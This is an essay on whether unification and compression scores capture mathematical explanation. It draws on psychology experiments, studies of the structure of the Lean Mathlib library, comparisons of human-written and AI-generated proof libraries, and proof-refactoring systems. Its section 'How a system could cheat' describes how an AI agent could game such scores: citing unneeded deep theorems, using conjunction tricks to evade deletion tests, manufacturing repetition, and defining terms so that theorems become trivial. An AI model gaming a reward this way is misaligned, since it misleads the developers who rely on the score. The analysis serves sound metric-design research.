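Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos apply a similar idea to proofs. As D'Alessandro describes their theory, a proof explains if it helps readers form schemas, mental structures that let them treat many pieces of information as one. A good proof makes the relevant information easy to pick out, connects with what the reader already knows, and divides the mental load between words and pictures. A proof may therefore explain something to an expert and not to a novice. But people's minds are similar enough that some features should help almost everyone.

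Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, objects that the theories of Friedman and Kitcher require far more computing power than any person or community has. The objection is strong if understanding consists in finding the most unified system. It is weaker against a score, because a program can compare systems it is given, and a reader can benefit from a well-organised text without knowing how it ranks. Evidence is still needed that readers do benefit.

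### What people prefer

Psychologists have mostly tested simplicity by varying the number of causes. Tania Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, told people about an alien with two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease that caused both or by two diseases that each caused one. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease.

Other participants learned how common the diseases were. If the single disease affects 1 alien in 100, for instance, and each of the others independently affects 1 in 5, then 1 alien in 25 has both of the others, and that pair is about four times as likely as the single disease. When the simpler explanation was less likely, as it is here, people needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured the more complex one. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how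 common its cause was.

Michael Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested what people count when they judge simplicity. Suppose one disease causes a symptom and also causes a second disease, which causes another symptom. This explanation includes two causes but leaves only one of them unexplained. Across four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, not those with fewer causes in total. This measure is close to Friedman's count of brute facts, and the result is probably the best experimental support for his idea. But the result shows only what people prefer, and in the same experiments, committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted people's memory of what they had observed.

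People do not always prefer an explanation that covers more. In *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Scope*, Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer (2011) compared explanations that differ in how many unobserved effects they predict. For example, one fault might make a machine's light blink, while another makes the light blink and the case grow warm. The light is blinking, and nobody can check the case. If the faults are equally common, they are equally likely, since both predict the only thing we know. Yet people tend to prefer the fault that predicts only the blinking and judge it more probable. A unification score would treat the faults alike, because the temperature of the case is not in the corpus. It would favour the second fault if someone found that the case was warm.

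The results for simplicity also differ when people judge real explanations. For *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate answers from the online forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and other sites. Simplicity did not predict high ratings. People preferred complex explanations that mentioned more causal mechanisms, perhaps because several causes together make the outcome seem inevitable.

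Newer studies partly reconcile these results. Samuel Johnson, J. J. Valenti and Frank Keil (2019) found in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely before they consider the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. People preferred simplicity more strongly when explaining physical systems than social ones. In *Not So Simple!*, Zemla and colleagues (2023) varied whether explanations described how their causes worked. People tended to prefer explanations with fewer causes when these mechanisms were left out, but more causes when they were included.

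None of these experiments tested Kitcher's measure directly, because an explanation with five causes may still follow a single argument pattern. But they undermine the assumption that people always prefer the explanation with the fewest elements. A proof shortened to raise its score might lose the intermediate steps that correspond to mechanisms, and readers might like it less.

### What people learn

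Liking an explanation is also poor evidence of having learned from it. In *Motivated to Learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) found that people who were satisfied with an explanation usually believed they had learned something useful, but there was only tenuous evidence that satisfaction was related to scores on multiple-choice and recall tests. Ratings from readers, including experts, therefore cannot replace tests of what they know afterwards.

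Experiments on learning give unification some support. Joseph Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight robots of two kinds. Body shape predicted the kind for six of the robots, while a subtler feature of the feet predicted it for all eight. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely. Those who described the robots remembered more details of individual ones. Trying to explain seems to make people look for a pattern that covers every case, as one would expect from the unification theory.

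The search for a pattern can also impair learning. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder (2013) gave people material in which the obvious pattern had exceptions. People who had to explain what they saw learned it less well than those who did not, because they kept applying the pattern to the exceptions. A text that presents its subject as more uniform than it is could have the same effect, even if every statement in it is true.

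These studies changed what learners did, but a score for texts concerns what learners read. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, comes closer to testing the value of a shared pattern. Participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story in which a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads.

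When people read only one story, adding a statement of the general principle did little to help them solve a medical problem. Reading and comparing two stories with the same solution helped more, and the statement became useful when it accompanied both. Readers apparently needed more than one example to learn the pattern. Each further example worsens the score under a measure based on description length, although the examples may be what makes the pattern usable.

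How well readers understand a proof also depends on how they read it. Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, gave some students a short booklet on how to explain each line of a proof to themselves. These students did better on a comprehension test than others who had read the same proof. Any score computed from the proof alone would be the same for both groups.

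A direct test of a unification score would vary only the proof, keeping the theorem and the readers' training the same. One group could study the uniform proof that a polynomial which changes sign must have a zero, and another the proof by transfer. Researchers could then ask both groups whether the theorem holds for fractions alone. It does not, since x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2 but is never zero at a fraction. Readers of the uniform proof may see why, because x² − 2 does not split into the required factors over the fractions. If they did better on such questions than the other group, a measure that ranked the transfer proof higher would be wrong about what people learn from the two proofs.

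## Scoring proof libraries written by people and by machines

An experiment with two proofs of one theorem can test a score, but Kitcher's procedure applies to a whole body of knowledge. It needs a corpus, a language and a record of every derivation. Libraries of computer-checked proofs supply all three, whereas philosophers had only sketches of genetics or chemistry to work with. Each library uses a single formal language, and software can list the earlier results that every proof relies on.

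Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean appeared in 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the work of rechecking proofs by hand. Its main library, Mathlib, has about 2.4 million lines, and people review every contribution. Lean's website compares Mathlib to the standard libraries that let programmers avoid writing basic data structures from scratch.

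### Lemmas and patterns

The reusable part of a proof library is the lemma, a theorem that people prove mainly to help prove others. For example, mathematicians need to prove only once that division is unique in every group. Anyone who later works with the turns of a mattress or the non-zero fractions can cite that lemma by name, as long as Lean can confirm that these form a group.

A general lemma like this resembles one of Kitcher's argument patterns. Its variables work as blanks, and the conditions on them as filling instructions. Substituting a particular group throughout the proof gives a derivation that fits the pattern.

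But two proofs can follow the same pattern without citing a common lemma. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a textbook that proves a theorem for groups written with multiplication and adds "similarly for the additive case". Lean needs a second theorem with its own proof, which a program generates from the first, so one pattern appears in the library as two theorems.

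Two proofs can also cite the same lemma and have nothing else in common. Li and colleagues treat Mathlib as a network in which each item links to the items it uses. The second most cited item is the rule that everything equals itself, with 69,580 citations. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic result about remainders on division, is not in the top 100. Li and colleagues calculate that Lean inserts 74.2% of all links automatically. For example, when someone writes a + 0 = a, Lean adds references to its definitions of addition and zero.

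They also find that 50.9% of links connect items in different namespaces, which are groups of related names, such as those for topology. This is weak evidence that the branches of mathematics are highly unified, because a link to the rule about equality also crosses a namespace boundary, and it connects topology to algebra only in the sense that both use equality.

A list of links also leaves out much of what Kitcher wanted to compare. The dependency graph in *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) records how often a proof uses each lemma but not in what order, so two proofs that use the same lemmas equally often in different ways look identical. The graph omits Kitcher's classification, which specifies which lines follow from which. One could recover it from the full proofs, which Lean stores, but someone would have to write a program that recognises when two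 proofs proceed in the same way.

Even the number of items in Mathlib depends on how one counts. Aksenov and colleagues count 463,661 in a version from October 2025, and Li and colleagues count 308,129 in one from February 2026. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counts 254,173 in a later version because it includes only items that an author wrote. The longest chain of dependencies has about 300 levels in Aksenov and colleagues' study and 84 in Li and colleagues'. A fixed language therefore gives a score the weakest grade of independence only if everyone also extracts the graph with the same program.

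### How much Mathlib compresses

Aksenov and colleagues measure how much work the names in Mathlib do. They treat the items in Lean's core library, such as the word "and", as primitives, and define three quantities for everything else:

- The depth of an item is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to the primitives. A primitive has depth 0.
- The wrapped length is the number of tokens, or words and symbols, in the item as its author wrote it.
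- The unwrapped length is the number of primitives that remain after replacing every name with what it stands for, again and again, until only primitives are left.

For an item u that refers to v₁ a total of w₁ times, to v₂ a total of w₂ times, and so on, the unwrapped length is

|u| = w₁|v₁| + w₂|v₂| + … + wₖ|vₖ|.

One example is the theorem that if A and B are both true, then B is true. Its statement and proof contain seven references, all to primitives, so its unwrapped length is 7 and its depth is 1. A lemma that referred to this theorem three times and to primitives twice would have an unwrapped length of 3 × 7 + 2 = 23 and a depth of 2.

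The longest item in Mathlib, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives. The unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth. The median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at all depths, so authors write about as much for a deep theorem as for an elementary one.

To explain these findings, Aksenov and colleagues compare definitions and lemmas to place notation for numbers. Writing 999 with only strokes takes 999 of them. With names for ten and a hundred, it takes 27 symbols (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones). A name for a thousand extends the range to 9,999 with nine more symbols. Each new name therefore lets someone write numbers about ten times as large using at most nine more symbols.

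The general model uses monoids. A monoid is a collection of things that we can join together, such as strings of letters, where the grouping makes no difference to the result. In a free abelian monoid, the order makes no difference either, so only the number of each letter matters, as with strokes. In a free monoid, the order does matter, as in ordinary text. Using only the letters a and b, we can make 1,001 different combinations of 1,000 letters if order doesn't matter, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, if it does.

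Naming strings shortens them much less when order matters, because there are so many strings to cover. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of named strings of each length grows only polynomially, for instance as the square of the length, some strings cannot be shortened by more than a fixed factor. Doing better would require the number of names to grow exponentially, and nobody could remember that many.

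The measurements from Mathlib look more like place notation, in which a few names shorten everything, than like the free monoid, even though order matters in a formal proof as it does in the free monoid. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics, the part that people discover and value, is a thin and highly compressible part of formal mathematics, which includes every valid deduction. As the permitted length increases, the amount of human mathematics grows polynomially, while formal mathematics grows exponentially.

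Some proofs do not compress, such as proofs that a random logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables makes it true. A random formula with many variables is easy to write down, but if it is unsatisfiable, the shortest proof is generally believed to be exponentially long, because one essentially has to check every assignment. No lemma shortens the proof, and hardly anyone would want to read it.

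In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) ask more generally whether conditions on the shape of the network of all provable statements could pick out human mathematics, without regard to what the statements mean. If so, a score based on those conditions would need no information about people's interests. But they call it a bold claim that the course of mathematics was predetermined, and compare its history to the evolution of life, which chance events could have sent in another direction.

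### Whether compression marks out human mathematics

Mathlib may not be a fair sample of the mathematics that people value. Its contributors write it for reuse and divide long proofs into lemmas, so the constant wrapped length could result from good editing. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors' choices and Lean's design partly shape the library. To show that compressibility distinguishes human mathematics, one would also have to measure other mathematics, such as work that people value but did not organise for reuse, or machine-written proofs.

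A worthless library can also produce the main findings. Such a library can start from any trivial statement, with each new lemma stating the previous one twice, joined by "and". Every lemma is equally short because it only has to name its predecessor. The unwrapped length doubles at every level, as place values do in base two, and reaches 10¹⁰⁴ after about 345 levels. This unification is spurious because the library compresses enormously but derives nothing that anyone wants to know.

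The model also fits the data less closely than it first appears to. In the model, names such as "ten" and "hundred" all have the same wrapped length, so wrapped length cannot predict unwrapped length. In Mathlib, however, each extra token of wrapped length multiplies the unwrapped length by about 1.3 (0.4 bits). Aksenov and colleagues can account for this if Mathlib mixes useful names with ordinary statements, but they have not found a way to identify the useful names. Unwrapped length does not distinguish mere abbreviations, including one of 7 tokens that unwraps to 10⁴⁸ primitives, from real unifications, such as the concept of a filter, which lets mathematicians prove facts about many kinds of limit at once.

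The paper also proposes two scores for how interesting a result is. Reductive compression is the unwrapped length divided by the wrapped length, so it is high when names shorten a result a lot. Deductive compression is the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, so it is high when a short statement needs a long proof. Fermat's last theorem would score high on both.

The second score has a simple counterexample, credited to Sam Buss. Let k be an enormous number with a short definition, and consider the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement is short, but in any sufficiently strong system the length of its proof must grow at least as fast as the square root of k. Increasing k can therefore make the score as high as we like, although few people would find the individual theorems interesting.

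Aksenov and colleagues therefore suggest also rewarding results that other valuable results depend on, using a method like Google's PageRank for web pages. A possible difficulty is that a method that follows links will tend to reach the rule that everything equals itself, because so many items in Li and colleagues' network cite it. Aksenov and colleagues try to correct for this by repeatedly restarting at results that compress well, but someone would have to tune how often the method restarts. They have not yet compared any of these scores with people's judgements of what is interesting.

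### Comparing seven libraries

Asher and Pellegrino compared Mathlib with six other Lean libraries. They call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it, and AI-generated if AI systems write it with little or no line-by-line review. Of the six, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics) are human-written, and FormalFrontier, Tau Ceti, CSLib Frontier and Atlas are AI-generated. Tau Ceti has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib.

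Their main statistic is the number of inline claims, which are intermediate facts that an author states and proves inside a longer proof. For example, a proof about a whole number n might first show that n² is even. Other proofs cannot cite this fact unless the author makes it a separate lemma. Otherwise, anyone who needs it elsewhere has to prove it again.

They also count private declarations, which are theorems or definitions that no other file can use. And they measure how much of a library's text belongs to items that exactly one other item uses.

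| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Private declarations | Text used only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 1.1% | 31% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 4.1% | 36% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 3.4% | 43% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 17.2% | 37% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 14.0% | 42% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 18.7% | 51% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 37.1% | 61% |

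The first two statistics and proof length each separate the groups completely. The median proof has 10 to 17 tokens in the human-written libraries and 22 to 49 in the AI-generated ones. Text used only once does not separate the groups, because PhysLib has more of it than FormalFrontier or Tau Ceti.

How often lemmas are reused is a better measure of unification than how many there are. Suppose that stating and proving a fact takes 50 tokens and citing a lemma takes 5. If three proofs need the fact, proving it inside each one takes 150 tokens, while one lemma and three citations take 65. If only one proof needs it, the lemma makes the library longer, at 55 tokens instead of 50. Much of Atlas and CSLib Frontier consists of long arguments divided into chains of lemmas that are each used only once.

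Measuring description length with ordinary file compression gives mixed results. The compressed proofs take 305 to 561 bits per theorem in the human-written libraries and 654 to 1,176 in the AI-generated ones. But if we ask instead how well the text of the proofs compresses, Atlas comes first, at 7.3 bits per token, and Mathlib comes last, at 12.3. Authors who turn repeated passages into lemmas remove the repetition that compression exploits. (Size also matters, since the larger areas of Mathlib tend to take more bits per token too.)

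Asher and Pellegrino also tried a variant of the compression measure that Aksenov and colleagues had applied only to Mathlib. They compared the unwrapped length with the number of tokens, on a logarithmic scale. Mathlib scores 73 and the AI-generated CSLib Frontier scores 74. The lowest and highest scores among the seven libraries, 42 and 201, both belong to human-written ones. Areas within Mathlib range from 16 to 229. The variant treats Lean's core library differently from the original measure, so it is not an exact replication, but the results count against the idea that this kind of compression distinguishes mathematics written by people from other valid mathematics.

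### Authorship, purpose and age

The differences in the table could have causes other than authorship. Mathlib is a reference work, but many AI-generated libraries aim at particular theorems, and an author aiming at one theorem has less reason to write lemmas that other theorems could use. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review. These proofs contain 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti and more than four times as many as the main library. So people who write for a similar purpose produce proofs with a similar structure.

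Purpose does not explain everything, however. Only 3.3% of the declarations in the archive are private, which is within the range of the human-written libraries and far below the 14% or more in the AI-generated ones. Asher and Pellegrino also checked whether the inline claims were concentrated in final results that no other item uses, and found the opposite. In Atlas, theorems that other items use average 3.47 inline claims, and the rest average 2.17.

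Subject is another possible cause. Some areas of Mathlib have 17 times as many inline claims per theorem as others. CSLib Frontier covers the same subject as CSLib but has about five times as many inline claims, and its median proof is 34 tokens instead of 12. However, these two libraries also differ in size and aim. Age may matter as well, because Mathlib's contributors have been reorganising it for years, while the other libraries are younger. A fairer comparison would give an AI-generated library several years of the same editing, or use an early version of Mathlib.

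The choice of statistics also makes the human-written and AI-generated libraries look more clearly separated. Asher and Pellegrino calculated several dozen statistics and reported those that best illustrated the differences, listing the rest in an appendix. They have not yet checked that the statistics change as they should when someone reorganises a library. Because they compared two human-written libraries with four AI-generated ones, they describe their results as observations about these libraries, not as an estimate of the effect of AI authorship.

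It is also unclear whether fewer inline claims would help a reader. Stating each fact as a separate lemma helps someone who wants to build on a library, but someone who wants to follow one proof may prefer to see the intermediate facts proved in place instead of looking up a dozen names in other files.

### Two versions of one proof

Libraries on different subjects prove different theorems, so Kitcher's rule (C) cannot rank them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be compared more closely because it has two very different versions that establish the same results. Rubinstein (2026) describes both in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the first with Anthropic's AI model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. It fills 175,187 files and has 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive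 map of the files. Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same five theorems and passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers had tried to shorten the first version. They found that deleting everything the final theorems did not need would remove only about 8% of the code, and their trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds tools, including whole theories missing from Mathlib.

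By that estimate, the final argument alone ran to more than a million lines, about 15 times as many as the entire rewritten proof. The rewriting must therefore have shortened the argument as well as the tools. Lines are a rough unit, though, because one line can hold much more than another. The count of 76,000 also excludes comments and blank lines. Including them brings the new version to 113,000 lines, which is still about 150 times shorter than the original.

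The length of a proof's first version is only an upper limit on the proof's description length. In this case, people and an AI lowered that limit by over 99% in five days, so a score computed on 20 November would mostly have measured how Claude happened to write the proof.

It is less clear that the new version is more unified. Friedman's count of brute facts is the same for both, since each depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The result under Kitcher's rules depends on which theorems count as conclusions. If only the final five count, the versions have equal conclusions and the comparison depends on their patterns. If every intermediate theorem counts, the first version may have the advantage, because it includes many more of them. The kernel had to check 1,484,729 declarations.

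The new version could be shorter because its lemmas are used more often, which would be a gain in unification. It could also be shorter because it relies more on Mathlib, whose lines are not counted, or on automated tactics, commands that tell Lean to search for proof steps. A tactic shortens the written proof without connecting any results. The number of lines does not show how much each of these contributed, but counting how often each version uses each lemma would help.

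The reduction is even weaker evidence about understanding. Jay estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This assumes that a line of its code would take up as much space on paper as a line of the original, which is unlikely because the compact version packs the same proof into far fewer lines.

Sernau's group also released an edition for people to read, which is about four times as long as the compact edition. It has roughly 300,000 lines of code, along with explanations and a guide to navigating the library. A score that rewarded only brevity would rank the compact edition higher.

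Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself, in the language of classical number theory. The first draft, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The second draft works through the simplest case in full, but it derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions and does not prove any of them outright. The drafts show that a proof can pass every check while an expert's account of it still has thirteen gaps. Both are older than the shortened proof, so they don't show whether it is easier to explain. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the original proof, they wrote that they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

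## Using unification as a target for machine-generated results

The readable edition of the Riemann proof and Rubinstein's guide both came after the proof. One could instead train a system to write readable proofs from the start. This requires a legibility target, a score for readability that the system learns to raise.

Most systems that prove theorems have no such target. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, and the systems' developers reward them for correct proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AI system Seed-Prover, which needed 4,357 lines of Lean to solve one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 16 times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary language. Making such a proof readable takes more than tidying. The mathematicians who wrote *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path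 models* (2026) from the output of another system, AxiomProver, had to understand the Lean code, reconstruct the ideas behind it and write a new account that left out the routine details.

A reward for brevity and reuse is attractive because it needs no model of the reader, and the history of mathematics offers some support for it. In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that Archimedes found the area of a parabolic segment by a method that anticipated calculus. For centuries, only a few brilliant mathematicians could apply the method to new problems. It became widely usable when people turned its pattern into named concepts such as limits and integrals. A system that looked for repeated patterns in its own proofs and named them might make its methods easier to reuse in the same way.

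### How library learning works

In library learning, a program builds its own stock of reusable functions or lemmas. An early example is DreamCoder, which learned to write programs for drawing pictures and editing text by combining simple functions into more complex ones. A basic version of the method has four steps:

1. Find fragments that occur repeatedly in the corpus.
2. Calculate how much shorter the whole corpus would become if each fragment had a name, and name the best ones.
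3. Replace every occurrence of those fragments with their names.
4. Search the rewritten corpus again, because the new names may themselves form repeated fragments.

Suppose a fragment of L tokens occurs n times. Writing it out each time takes nL tokens. Turning it into a lemma takes L tokens for the proof, s for the statement and c for each citation, or L + s + nc in total. The saving is therefore

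(n − 1)L − nc − s.

With a citation cost of 5 tokens and a statement cost of 15, the saving for different fragments is:

| Length of fragment (L) | Number of uses (n) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | −20 |
| 40 | 2 | 15 |
| 400 | 2 | 375 |
| 6 | 10 | −11 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 979 |

A system that follows this rule will remove any lemma that is used only once, since moving its proof to the place where it is needed saves 20 tokens. But such a lemma may help a reader by dividing a long argument into stages or isolating its one surprising step. Zhou and colleagues worked with the main library of Metamath, a proof checker simpler than Lean. About 4,000 of the library's 27,220 theorems were used only once. At 20 tokens each, removing them all would save 80,000 tokens.

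The rule also favours short fragments that occur very often. The six-token fragment in the last row saves more than the 400-token argument that two proofs share, although the long argument is more likely to contain an idea worth naming.

### What people name and what machines find

Zhou and colleagues tried to learn from people which proof fragments deserve a name. They took proofs that cite a theorem, replaced the citation with the theorem's own proof, and trained a neural network to pick out the inserted part. On theorems it had not seen in training, the network picked out exactly the right part 19.6% of the time. They also selected the 1,923 most frequent fragments, and only 1.7% of these were theorems in the library. The two percentages measure different things, but frequency alone is clearly a poor guide to what people name. A rule that also considered length might do better.

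The network also proposed 1,923 new theorems. Only 684 of them were useful for rewriting the library, but they removed 407,539 nodes, which are roughly the steps of a proof. The ten most frequently used theorems generally had fewer than ten nodes each, yet they accounted for more than 78% of this reduction. The network found 16 of the new theorems in the library's original proofs. These were used an average of 733.5 times each, but one theorem accounted for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses.

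Such theorems can still help a machine. A prover trained on the rewritten library proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, compared with 557 before. The steps of a large formal library also prove millions of small statements, and people name and reuse only a tiny fraction of them. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) ranked the rest by estimated usefulness and gave the best ones to automated provers, which then proved significantly more theorems. Better performance by a prover is therefore weak evidence that a new lemma would mean anything to a person.

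### Whether systems reuse what they learn

A system can also fill a library with lemmas that it never reuses. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined LEGO-Prover, which writes formal proofs and stores lemmas for later problems. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had learned, only one appeared word for word in the solutions to two different problems, and none appeared in three. When each problem had its own store, so that problems could not share lemmas, the system solved only one fewer of twelve problems. A second system, TroVE, writes Python functions to answer mathematical questions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused its functions in only three correct answers.

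The results were similar with newer language models. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, found no lemma that LEGO-Prover had reused word for word in 273 successful proofs. In one comparison, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and a simpler method without a library solved 23.1%, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing power. With equal computing power, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, and its advantage was within the margin of error.

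These results show that storing lemmas is not enough to produce a unified library. They do not test whether rewarding reuse would work, because neither system received such a reward. The test problems may also have had too little in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected this of TroVE's questions, whose shared parts were already in Python's standard libraries.

More recent papers report better results. *DreamProver* (2026) describes a system that generalises its lemmas, merges similar ones and removes others, which improves its results on later theorems. In *ProofEvolve* (2026), a system solved 19.8% of a set of artificial problems when its library could grow, and 7.3% when the library was emptied before each problem. The experimenters had built the later problems from lemmas in the earlier ones, so there was plenty to reuse.

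Another experiment in *ProofEvolve* used a fixed library and showed a model relevant earlier proofs. Over three runs, the model succeeded in 351 cases where it had failed without them. In 322 of these, the new proof did not copy any earlier proof word for word. The model seems to have reused ways of arguing, which is closer to Kitcher's idea of a pattern than citing a lemma is. A reward that counted only citations would miss this kind of unification.

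### Shortening proofs and designing lemmas

The simplest target is the length of a single proof. Gu and colleagues trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs. The reward increased with the percentage reduction and was zero if the new proof was invalid. Repeated shortening cut proofs by an average of 87% on a standard set of competition problems and 57% on a harder set. One proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. The length measure ignores comments and counts a long name the same as a short one, so deleting explanations or using cryptic names doesn't increase the reward.

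Some of the shorter proofs were much slower to check, because the model had replaced an efficient argument with brute force, such as trying every number in a range. Gu and colleagues then ran the procedure again with checking time as the target. The slow proofs disappeared, and the resulting proofs were only slightly longer. But a proof that a computer checks quickly may still be hard for a person to follow.

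A reward for brevity can also conflict with good style. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) recommends choosing the tactic that does exactly what its plain-language description says, because this shows a reader most clearly how the proof works. A system that minimises length will use one powerful tactic instead of several informative ones.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, doubt that any single automatic score would work. Rewarding brevity encourages compressed code, and rewarding the number of lemmas encourages "fake modularity", in which a system cuts a proof into pieces that are no clearer than the whole. Their system is modelled on how people revise proofs. It extracts promising fragments, designs more general lemmas from them, proves those lemmas and rewrites the original proof to use them.

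One of their examples is a problem about compact sets of rational numbers. A set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The problem is to show that for any list of compact sets K₀, K₁, K₂, …, some compact set does not fit inside any of them. For each n, we choose a rational number qₙ within 1/(n + 1) of zero but outside Kₙ. These numbers converge to zero, so together with zero they form a compact set. This set does not fit inside any Kₙ, because it contains qₙ.

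The original machine-written proof was 86 lines long, and many of those lines showed why the last set is compact. A standard AI refactoring tool moved that part into a lemma about this kind of set, which left 84 lines. Proof-Refactor instead stated two general facts. One is that every non-empty open set of rational numbers contains a point outside any given compact set. The other is that a sequence converges to x if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of x. With the second fact, the proof could use an existing Mathlib theorem about convergent sequences, and it shrank to 52 lines.

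The proof uses each of the two new lemmas only once, so a program that looked for repeated fragments would not have found them. Yet they shortened the whole proof by connecting it to Mathlib. Judging each lemma by how often it is used can therefore miss a good reorganisation that a measure of total length would detect.

An AI judge gave Proof-Refactor an average score of 4.19 on 96 problems, against 3.75 for the standard tool, with one of the larger gains in readability. On twelve other problems, it scored 4.27 against 3.96, although it removed only 4.5% of the words, compared with 8.3% for the standard tool. In a further comparison on a smaller set of problems, its average was 0.31 higher, but it lost on 52.2% of the problems and won on 39.1%.

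People also reviewed 28 of the problems and preferred the same version as the AI judge on 21. Random guessing would agree on about 14. The reviewers used the same criteria as the judge and were not tested on their understanding. Nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 in which people read the original and rewritten versions of such proofs and then answered questions about them, so it is unknown whether any of these tools improves understanding.

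Legibility can also change while length and reuse stay the same. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) compares a proof to a lecture at a blackboard, where the speaker erases each result once no remaining step uses it. Suppose we want to derive R from P, Q and "if P, then if Q then R". If we write all three premises first, the board holds three statements at once. If we start with P and the conditional, we can replace them with "if Q then R" before writing Q, and the board never holds more than two.

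Lindsay and colleagues reordered the steps of 47,248 Metamath proofs in this way. In the proof that there is no largest prime, the first step was not needed until 47 steps later. Moving it and reordering the rest reduced the largest number of results to remember at any step from 9 to 6, and the total over all steps from 224 to 137. They did not test readers either, and they describe memory load only as a proxy for effort. But if the order of steps matters to readers, a unification score will not reflect that, because the score is the same for every order.

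### How a system could cheat

The interest scores that Aksenov and colleagues propose are meant to guide AI agents as they explore mathematics. But an agent could raise a result's reductive compression, the ratio of unwrapped to wrapped length, by citing a deep theorem that the proof does not need. Suppose a result takes 50 tokens and unwraps to a million primitives, for a score of 20,000. Adding a five-token reference to the longest item in Mathlib, which unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives, raises the score to about 2 × 10¹⁰².

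The extra reference is an idle clause, like "hexable" in the salt example, and the same deletion test would detect it. But an agent could get around this test by using the deep theorem D to prove "P and D", and then deriving P from that. Deleting D breaks this proof, even though P never depended on D. Aksenov and colleagues themselves warn that the score could bias an agent towards abstraction for its own sake.

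An agent that chooses its own theorems can also create repetition. If it proves 1,000 slight variations of one fact, each with the same 40-token fragment, naming that fragment saves 34,945 tokens. If developers rewarded tokens saved, they would be rewarding the agent for removing repetition it had created. To prevent this, they would have to fix the list of theorems in advance and reward a short total length instead of a large reduction.

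Fixing the list is not enough if the agent also writes the definitions. The easiest way to shorten a proof may be to define a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Lean would accept the result, so someone has to check that the formal statement means what it should. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that, for ten proofs OpenAI released, this requires reading only 0.263% of the Lean code. But a specialist who also reads Lean could read 223 lines quickly and still need days to decide whether they express what the mathematician Alain Connes conjectured. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert had checked this part. Shortening the proofs would not have made the check easier.

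### Who benefits from the saving

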